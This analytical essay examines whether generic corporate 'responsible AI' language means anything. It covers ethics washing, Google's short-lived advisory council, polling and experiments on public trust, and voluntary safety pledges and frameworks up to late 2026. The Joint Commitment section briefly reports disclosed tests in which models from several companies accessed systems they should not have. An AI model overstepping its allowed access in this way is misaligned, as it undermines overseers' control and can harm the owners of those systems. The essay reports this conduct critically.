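A company can publish an empty statement without intending to deceive. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources and help an organisation survive, whether or not they improve its work. The paper is the original account of decoupling, in which organisations keep such structures separate from what staff do every day.

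On this account, an AI company might appoint a head of responsible AI because its customers and competitors expect one. The engineers carry on as before, and everyone involved may think the appointment was a good idea. Careful and careless companies face the same expectations, so both make the appointment and publish the statement that goes with it. That would produce percentages like the 90% and 85% in the example even if none of the companies were cynical.

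Other researchers think a gap between words and conduct can be useful. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (CSR is corporate social responsibility) argues that such gaps can stimulate improvement, even when an organisation doesn't fully live up to its aspirations. A company may find a public promise of fair AI hard to ignore, because engineers can cite it when they ask for a bias test and critics can quote it if the company refuses.

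Some evidence supports part of this mechanism. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* studied a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability, and found that its high aspirations had raised employees' moral expectations of it. When a company fails to meet such expectations, its staff may call it a hypocrite. That gives managers a reason to improve, but also a reason to promise less next time. A study of one admired company can't show which response is more common.

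Vague wording probably makes it harder for staff to hold a company to its promise. They can fairly easily hold it to "we will test every model for bias", but if it has only promised to be responsible, they first have to win an argument about what "responsible" means.

### The objection to "responsible use"

All of these accounts concern whether a company means what it says about responsible AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney object to the phrase itself. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), they describe people who acknowledge the technology's harms but still "hold space" for responsible use, a position they call an "untenable middle ground".

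In their essay, Bender and Muldowney list habits they have noticed in people who defend that position. Some hear criticism of a system as an accusation against its users. Some point to people with real unmet needs, such as patients who can't get medical advice, as though the need proved that a chatbot was a good way to meet it. Others say AI is dangerous for most people but that they themselves know how to use it carefully. Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know that they are safe.

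The objection implies that talk of "responsible use" skips the question of whether to use the technology at all. If a police force promises to use face recognition responsibly at protests, people discuss accuracy rates and storage periods instead of whether the police should scan protesters. For a reader, the most reliable information in the promise is that the police intend to use face recognition.

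The argument is weaker as an objection to every use of the phrase. Bender and Muldowney describe optical character recognition, software that turns images of text into editable text, as useful for research and journalism. They would say this is a reason to stop calling it "AI", and they recommend discussing each technology separately and asking what need it meets. But someone who did that might well conclude that one use of a chatbot was acceptable under certain conditions, and "responsible use" would be a natural, if vague, name for it. The phrase is most harmful when an author uses it instead of examining the technology this way. Google's 2018 principles at least addressed whether to use AI, by naming applications the company would not pursue.

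### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019, about nine months after publishing those principles, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which gave outsiders an unusually clear case for testing these ideas. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that eight outside experts would consider problems such as face recognition and fairness. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

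One of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined the seat within days. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter asking Google to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to what they called her "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*.

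Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. The council had named members and a schedule. Google replaced it with generic responsibility language, promising in a note added to the original announcement, "We'll continue to be responsible in our work".

Decoupling describes the council's design well. For Biddle and colleagues, an ethics office has power only if other departments depend on its work and would struggle without it. Google's council consisted of unpaid outsiders whose advice the company could ignore, and its closure disrupted nothing. Several experts MIT Technology Review consulted made similar criticisms. One said such a group must be able to refuse projects, and another doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers change constantly.

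Bryson (2019), a member of the council, disagreed that this made it pointless. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson reported that the members were going to spend a full day of their first meeting looking for weaknesses in a proposed policy on face recognition. Bryson wrote that the council was meant to think differently from the people inside Google, not to control the company. Non-binding advice can still change a decision, so the council might have had some influence, but nobody can know because it never met.

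The case for calling Google's council ethics washing is weaker than the council's reputation suggests. Critics have called it the "most acute example" of the practice, and Biddle and colleagues consider it a good illustration. But in its announcement Google promised only "diverse perspectives to inform our work", which is roughly what an advisory council provides. Biddle and colleagues also accept that a company with a powerless ethics office isn't necessarily ethics washing. Metzinger's definition requires an intention to delay or replace regulation, and the public record of those nine days doesn't establish one. Kowitt reports that Google formed the council partly in response to staff protests over Maven, its Pentagon drone contract.

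The idea that words can later bind a company explains the council's end better than its beginning. In extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, staff use the company's own language against it, arguing that her appointment "directly contravenes Google's stated values". The council was gone within four days, and the organisers claimed credit, tweeting "we did this together" (Common Dreams, 2019).

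The staff had asked Google to replace one council member, ideally with people from vulnerable communities, but Google abolished the whole council. Google's stated values helped the staff block the appointment, but not get the oversight they wanted. The staff also had power apart from those values, because thousands of engineers would have been hard to replace and they had already forced Google to give up Project Maven.

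The council episode is also a poor guide to the rest of Google's work on responsible AI, which included training and software such as model cards.

### Why intent is hard to read

Google's motives remain uncertain even in the case of the council, where the evidence includes a public announcement, leaked disagreements and a member's own account. A single sentence on a website provides much less evidence, and both a sincere author and a cynical one can write "We develop AI responsibly".

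A company also rarely has one intention, so there may be no useful answer to the question of what it meant by a responsibility statement. An ethicist may draft the page hoping to change how engineers work, a lawyer may remove the dates to avoid a lawsuit, and a chief executive may approve the result because a competitor has something similar. In that case, the published page is vague mainly because of the lawyer, who wasn't trying to make the company look good.

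Vagueness has other innocent causes. An author may not yet know which tests will work, or a committee may agree on a word only because its members interpret it differently. Readers could not have told from the European guidelines alone whether the red lines were missing because of industry pressure, honest disagreement or a shortage of time. Metzinger could offer an explanation because he had been in the meetings. Drafts and internal emails can provide similar evidence, although a deleted phrase alone doesn't show why somebody wanted it removed.

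Biddle and colleagues reviewed 15 published definitions of ethics washing and found that all of them describe a show of ethics that doesn't match conduct or intentions. Their own test leaves out intent and judges conduct, because outsiders can observe it. An investigator can ask whether an ethics office has the right to refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and how large its budget is. The answers can still mislead, since an office with real power may enforce its principles only when convenient.

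Biddle and colleagues also think that a company that advertises its ethics has an obligation to answer such questions, and that a failure to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing. They allow for exceptions, which seems wise, since a small company may ignore a researcher's questionnaire for lack of time. A failure to answer would be more informative if most companies answered, just as a missing statement is informative when nearly everyone publishes one. A large company can have its press office write a polished reply, but that reply is weak evidence unless it includes something outsiders can check, such as the record of a project that the company's ethics office stopped.

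## How readers and the public respond

A promise to develop AI responsibly should barely change a careful reader's opinion of a company. Ordinary readers may respond differently, but the evidence is mostly indirect. No published study appears to have repeatedly shown people generic statements about AI ethics and measured the effect. Pollsters have tracked opinion about AI in general, and researchers have run experiments on related kinds of wording.

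### Awareness, likelihood, worry and trust

Suppose a bank puts "We are committed to using AI fairly" above its online loan application. The sentence could change several things about an applicant:

- awareness (she learns that lending software can be unfair)
- estimated likelihood (how probable she thinks it is that the software will treat her unfairly)
- worry (how much the possibility bothers her)
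- trust in the bank

If a bank mentions unfair software, an applicant who had never thought about it might start to worry and also trust the bank more for raising it. People can also worry about an event they think is unlikely because it would be terrible. A survey can't distinguish these reactions if its only question is whether people are "concerned" about AI.

### What the polls found

Several American polls from 2026 together cover all four reactions, though none was designed to. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly poll run with Bentley University.

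| Reaction | What the poll measured | 2026 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People who call themselves knowledgeable about AI (Gallup) | 70% | 64% in 2024 |
| Likelihood | People who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Worry | People more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 37% in 2021 |
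| Trust | People with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% | 59% in 2024 |
| Trust | People who trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 27% | 31% in 2025 |

These questions are all imperfect measures. Someone can know a lot about AI without having heard of a particular risk. On the worry question, respondents say whether the growing use of AI makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026), so a person whose excitement has faded can move into the "more concerned" group without worrying any more.

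The trust questions are as vague as the language they might help to evaluate. Bentley University asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" without defining "responsibly", so one person may answer with layoffs in mind and another with privacy.

Answers about trust also depend on whom the question names. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, compared with the 59% who lacked confidence in the companies. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though that doesn't mean 73% expect a catastrophe.

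Many Americans also think the technology is moving too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues put the share at 63%, and an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put it at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The largest international survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. As The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* (2025) reports, only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits. Regular use is evidently a poor indicator of trust. The 46% can't be compared directly with the American figures, because trusting an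 AI system is different from trusting the company that sells it.

People who tell pollsters they are worried about AI may not think about it much otherwise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. When respondents ranked society's problems without prompting, they put AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change.

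### Why the trend proves so little

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. Responsibility language was spreading at the same time, including on OpenAI's website. The polls don't support the conclusion that this language alarmed people, or even that it failed to reassure them.

The effect of responsibility language on public concern is hard to measure because nobody knows how concerned people would have been without it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and news about deepfakes, cheating and lost jobs followed. Suppose those events alone would have raised concern to 60%, but company statements reassured eight in every hundred people. Pew would have measured 52%, the same figure it would have found if the events alone would have raised concern only to 45% and the statements had alarmed another seven in every hundred.

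Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023 while companies have gone on publishing. This looks like better evidence that the language has no effect, but the steady total combines large changes in opposite directions. The share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Supporters of both parties see much the same company websites, so politics is a more likely explanation for these changes than corporate wording.

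Only an experiment that randomly assigns readers to different wordings can separate the effect of the language from other influences. Comparing people who have read many ethics statements with people who have read few can't do this, since those who read a company's page on responsible AI may have been worried already.

### Reassurance, cynicism or inattention

Generic responsibility language could reassure readers, raising their trust and perhaps lowering their estimate of the danger. It could also make them cynical, so that they trust the company less because it seems to be hiding something. Or they could ignore it. Reactions could differ between people, or change over time in the same person. For example, someone might be reassured by the first statement they read, be bored by the tenth, and after a scandal think all ten were dishonest.

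In a direct test, researchers would show people ordinary-looking company pages over several weeks. Some pages would include a generic statement, some a specific commitment and some neither. The researchers would ask separately about awareness, likelihood, worry and trust. Existing experiments differ from this design in important ways, but each is relevant to at least one of the predictions.

### Labels and descriptions

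The closest experiment is Dorsch and Deroy's *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024). They gave 478 people a definition, attributed to experts, of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read three short scenarios about AI that helps drivers plan a route, park or steer. The scenarios differed between the groups only in the label and related words.

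The label "trustworthy" made no statistically significant difference to 11 of the 13 outcomes, including general trust, overall attitude and intention to use the technology. People who saw it agreed more strongly that the AI "cares about our well-being", with about 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher rating. They also expected the AI to be slightly easier to learn, but that result only just reached significance and could easily be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested.

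The result about caring is statistically stronger, but participants had just read a definition in which trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms" and may have been repeating it. If the effect is real, the reassurance is odd, because people saw the machine as kind but were no keener to use it.

This is modest evidence against a large reassuring effect. The estimate for general trust is imprecise, compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of a higher rating to about 50% higher odds. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it would show no difference if both words reassured people equally.

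*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) found much larger effects from describing what a company does. In the study, 600 people in Singapore each rated 40 imaginary AI companies, the first 13 as practice. Five sentences described each company, covering its attitude to society, its standards, its data, the reliability of its technology and how much it explained. Each sentence had a favourable, a middling and an unfavourable version.

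A company with the unfavourable version of all five sentences scored about 2.9. Following national standards instead of internal ones added 0.47, and international standards added 0.62. Giving "selective explanations" of its technology instead of none added 0.87, and "full explanations" added 1.82. Technology that could handle many complex situations, instead of only standard ones, added 0.14.

People therefore seem to reward outside standards over a company's own code of conduct. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The effect found in Singapore may differ in size elsewhere, though. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States.

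One of the sentences resembles generic responsibility language. Companies that "envision the benefits" of their technology for society but ignore customers' feedback scored 0.69 higher than companies that neither envision the benefits nor use the feedback. Ratings rose by a further 0.84 if the company did both.

However, the researchers presented every sentence as a fact about the company rather than the company's own claim, so participants had no reason to suspect exaggeration. Participants also compared dozens of companies in a row, which would have drawn their attention to small differences that a visitor to one website would miss.

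The experiment also did not vary how specific the wording was. The statement "The company adheres to international industry-specific standards and guidelines" names no standard and would score at most two on the five-part test. Participants who gave high marks for "full explanations" never saw an explanation. This is slightly worrying because it suggests that a company might gain trust by announcing its openness, regardless of what it then disclosed.

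### When people catch a company in a false claim

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on the cynical prediction. 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL, that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then read that they had fallen ill, that the policy covered less than they had expected, and whether PWXL had in fact used AI to calculate their coverage.

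They then rated their attitude to the company from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). These are the average ratings:

| | PWXL claimed to use AI | PWXL claimed not to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It did use AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared companies that had made the same claim about whether they used AI. Among those that denied using it, the company that lied scored 1.27 points lower than the honest one, a large difference (0.97 standard deviations). Participants were also less willing to renew their policy with the lying company, by 0.78 standard deviations, and felt more betrayed. Among those that claimed to use AI, the lying and honest companies scored almost the same. The researchers conclude that hiding the use of AI damages a company but falsely claiming to use it has no effect.

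The second half of that conclusion depends on which ratings are compared. When PWXL didn't use AI, it was rated 3.39 if it said so and 2.44 if it falsely claimed to use AI, a drop of almost a full point. When it did use AI, denying it lowered the rating by only 0.37. Averaged over companies that did and didn't use AI, the dishonest ones scored 2.28 and the honest ones 2.94.

Of the four companies, only the honest one without AI stands out. People may have disliked any link between AI and their insurance, whether the company claimed it or they discovered it themselves. Participants were roughly neutral about AI in general before the experiment, but the experiment tested an unusually unpopular use of it, software that decides who pays a medical bill.

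The experiment suggests that people punish a company when its words and conduct conflict. But participants punished PWXL after the researchers had told them the truth, and generic responsibility language is hard to expose this way. If PWXL had promised only to "use AI responsibly", participants would have had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing payout broke the promise. Researchers could easily find out how many think it did by rerunning the experiment with that wording.

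### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI companies fear that dramatic talk about human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

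The researchers had learned from their first experiment that a single question about risk could mix several judgements, so in the third they asked separately whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Participants thought existential disasters were less likely than immediate harms, but about as serious if they happened. Separate questions would also help in a study of responsibility language.

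Headlines about existential risk raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted readers from those harms, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

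These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present-day harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants saw the headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, adds that the experiments don't show whether such stories affect the priorities of institutions, funders and regulators.

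The headlines were also warnings rather than statements of good intent. They show that a little text about AI can change what people think it could do, though only by about a quarter of a point. A bland sentence about responsibility would probably do less. Such a sentence might mostly affect trust in companies, which the main questions in the third experiment didn't cover.

People seem to respond more strongly to messages about particular people and problems. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They also report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. The paper comes from advocacy organisations looking for an effective campaign, and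 searches are a crude measure of concern. Still, the findings suggest that most readers will react little to a sentence about benefiting "all of humanity".

### Vague green claims and ignored warnings

Companies have made vague environmental claims for decades, so there is more research on how people respond to them than on how people respond to generic responsibility language about AI. That research is only an indirect guide to the AI case, partly because consumers have had much longer to learn what "eco-friendly" tends to mean.

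Schmuck, Matthes and Naderer (2018) showed people advertisements with either vague or false environmental claims. The false claims made people suspect greenwashing, the environmental equivalent of ethics washing, but the vague claims didn't, even among people who knew or cared more about the environment. If readers treat AI ethics statements the same way, vagueness alone won't make them cynical.

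Information about a company's record can change this. In an earlier experiment, Nyilasy, Gangadharbatla and Paladino (2014) told people whether a company's environmental performance was good or poor. A poor record damaged attitudes more when people had also seen the company's green advertising. Even when the record was good, people who had seen an advertisement liked the company less than people who had seen none. This supports the cynical prediction, but cynicism may require knowing the company's record, and most people who read that a company develops AI responsibly are not shown one.

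The argument that readers pay little attention to generic responsibility language draws on research into computer warnings. Anderson and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. Outside the laboratory, Vance and colleagues (2018) found that people paid less and less attention to phone-app warnings over three weeks.

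Habituation to one text can also spread to others that look like it. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent request shown to more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users agreed more readily when the request resembled an ordinary software licence, apparently because they had learned elsewhere to click past licences. In the same way, a reader could skip a company's first statement on AI ethics because it resembles many other companies' statements.

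The comparison is limited because a security warning interrupts people and makes them choose, whereas a statement about responsible AI requires no response, and many people will never open the page it is on. Investors' weaker reactions to AI-drafted filings are also consistent with inattention, though those filings may simply have contained less news.

Even text that people barely notice might persuade them a little. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students became more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false. Repetition could therefore make "this company is responsible" feel truer to someone who never thinks about it. But the students were judging general knowledge statements and had no reason to suspect a motive behind them, whereas a company has an obvious motive to praise itself.

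## Whether general language weakens concrete safety commitments

A general statement that readers ignore can still do harm if it replaces a specific commitment. Suppose a developer plans to announce that an outside auditor will test its next model by March, and its lawyers persuade it to publish "We develop AI responsibly" instead. Few readers would notice the change, but if the company then skipped the tests, nobody could use the statement to show that it had broken a commitment.

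Critics and defenders of company promises disagree about how often general language weakens concrete safety commitments. Their arguments fall into four accounts of what this language does, each with different predictions.

| Account | What general language does | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | It takes the place of specific promises | Specific promises vanish or never appear, while general ones stay |
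| Delay | It persuades lawmakers to wait | Lawmakers point to company promises as a reason not to act |
| Groundwork | It gives lawmakers shared terms to build on | Laws reuse the terms and add duties and penalties |
| No effect | Nothing | Companies respond to money, law and accidents, whatever they have written |

More than one account can be right, since the same words could delay one law and prepare the ground for another.

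### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary pledges at the Biden administration's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. Some of the pledges are fairly easy to check, such as the one to publish reports on significant new models. Others are so broad that almost any AI developer could claim to meet them, such as the one to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

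*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average was only 17% on the pledge to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

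The result fits the replacement account, in which companies talk about safety in general and neglect the costly parts, because protecting weights is expensive and customers can't see it. But the scores measure what companies disclose, so a zero could also reflect a sensible decision not to describe defences to thieves. Or it could reflect the pledge's poor wording, which asked companies only to invest in security and left the researchers to decide how much was enough.

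The easier pledge, to publish reports, was also open to dispute. In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without a safety report, then published one weeks later. Critics called this a broken promise. Google replied that the first release had been experimental, so the dispute was over what counts as a release.

The pledges were presented as a step towards law. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September group, the companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on much the same issues took effect. According to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration announced an executive order and plans for bipartisan legislation at the same time as the July pledges.

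President Biden signed the order that October, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress had still not passed a law on such models by December 2026. Trump's election explains at least as much of the more than three years without a law as the voluntary pledges do.

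### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is like a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own before the Paris summit in February 2025.

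That promise specified the companies, a date and an action anyone could check, and most of the companies kept it. They did less well on the frameworks' promised contents. They had also promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, but had not agreed how precise the definition had to be.

In the most detailed assessment so far, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where mistakes can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would accept, to say which abilities would make them pause development, or to look systematically for risks they hadn't thought of.

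The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how to estimate the chance of an accident and AI developers have not. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices found across the twelve documents. Companies have less excuse for falling short of that figure, because they can't easily argue that nobody knows how to write a precise rule when a competitor has already written one.

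The assessment covers what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. It also predates several revisions made in 2026.

Google and OpenAI published general statements of values for years before they wrote frameworks with rules about dangerous abilities. The statements evidently didn't stop them from writing the frameworks, which counts against the simplest version of the view that general language replaces concrete commitments. The frameworks might still have come sooner, or been stricter, if the general statements hadn't satisfied people first.

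### What Google deleted and what it kept

Google's AI principles are the clearest case of a company removing specific wording while keeping general wording. The 2018 version had a section ruling out weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and any technology whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google replaced the page in February 2025 and dropped that section.

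Google kept the phrase about international law and human rights in the new version, but as part of an aim instead of a limit. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility and those principles. The new page also keeps the promise to avoid unfair bias, and "responsible development and deployment" is one of its three headings.

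Google's old promise not to build weapons scores two points on the five-part test, because it names the company and because a reporter who found a weapons contract could show that Google had broken it. The new promise of "appropriate" oversight scores one point, for naming the company.

The old exclusions seem to have had some effect while they lasted. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. Google may have withdrawn because of its principles, or it may have cited them as a respectable reason to leave a competition it expected to lose.

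The replacement account predicts this deletion, but the general language needn't have caused it. When Google announced the change, it pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. A company that wanted defence work in 2025 would have had to remove a ban on weapons whether or not the rest of the page included language about responsibility. The general language may have made the removal less awkward, because Google could still publish a page of AI principles afterwards.

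The deletion also drew attention because the old wording was specific. Journalists could compare the two pages and name what was missing. If Google had promised in 2018 only to be responsible, it could have taken up weapons work without changing the wording.

### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, combines general and specific language in two pages. Free Press Journal quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a sentence any company could sign. They then agreed to set up four layers of control:

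- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports

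The clause about hacking is the most demanding of these. The word "ensure" means that even one break-in would violate it, and victims can report a break-in. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they shouldn't have. Each of those incidents would have breached this clause. The companies apparently made their most checkable promise about the problem that had just embarrassed them, which suggests that events influenced the text more than earlier statements of principle did.

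In September the four layers had no dates. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that President Trump set up a task force the following week, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force's early language was no more precise than the companies'. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", which doesn't specify what would count as a failure or what would happen next.

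On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Three days later, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) said the January deadline covered "control standards" and board reviews. The difference between controls and control standards could matter, because a company can agree on a standard well before its controls work.

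Reporters also disagree about how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse calls them "binding" but says it is unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed one. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself "nonbinding". The FTC punishes companies for deceiving consumers and has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might be able to treat a missed deadline the same way, but a promise made at the White House differs from one made to customers.

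A company could meet the accord's December deadline without much scrutiny. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls, just as it could by giving full access to a firm with no ties to it. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

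More precise wording was available when the accord was signed. Eleven days earlier, more than 100 researchers and others had published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on the evaluators' findings. It also asked that evaluators have full editorial control and be open about their methods and findings. Under the accord, a board committee receives the auditors' reports, but the passages quoted in the press contain no promise to publish them, so outsiders may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

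Showing that the companies replaced the researchers' terms with the single word "independent" would require evidence that someone proposed the stricter terms during the negotiations and someone else removed them. The document was two pages long and had to be something six competitors and a president could all sign in one day, so it was probably never going to define conflicts of interest.

Publication alone wouldn't be enough either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. The accord does call for companies to fix problems, but each company's own staff and board decide whether it has done so.

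### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, the day after the American deadlines, a British foundation published ten principles for AI. King Charles had met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions of international affairs, worked out the text with them in confidential talks. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headlines, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design".

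It isn't clear who, if anyone, has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names most of these companies only as employers of people who contributed. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying "we welcome" the principles, which is weaker than agreeing to be bound by them.

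LaCasse also says it is unclear how binding they are, but Thesis9 calls them voluntary, with no penalties and no body to check compliance. That seems legally correct, because a private foundation can't impose duties on companies that haven't signed a contract with it.

The wording gets firmer in news coverage. The headline principle is that AI "should be" safe and honest, with no one named as responsible for making it so. LaCasse summarizes this as a promise that developers "will build" such models.

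The headlines also leave out the more useful parts of the document. Each principle comes with "practical implications", according to Thesis9, which cites Politico. One is a right of appeal to a human in high-stakes decisions involving AI, in fields such as health, justice, education and security. A patient or defendant would know if a hospital or court offered no such appeal. British data protection law already gives people a similar right when software alone makes a significant decision about them, so the principle extends that protection to decisions in which AI plays only a part.

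The five-part test gives these results for the two documents:

| Part | Joint Commitment on auditors, September | The same clause with its December deadline | Dumfries: "safe, honest, and transparent by design" | Dumfries: appeal to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Yes: the companies | Yes: the companies | No | No |
| Observable action | Yes: partner with an auditor | Yes: partner with an auditor | No | Yes: offer an appeal |
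| Threshold or quantity | No | No | No | No |
| Date | No | Yes: 31 December 2026 | No | No |
| Consequence for failure | No | No | No | No |
| Score | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

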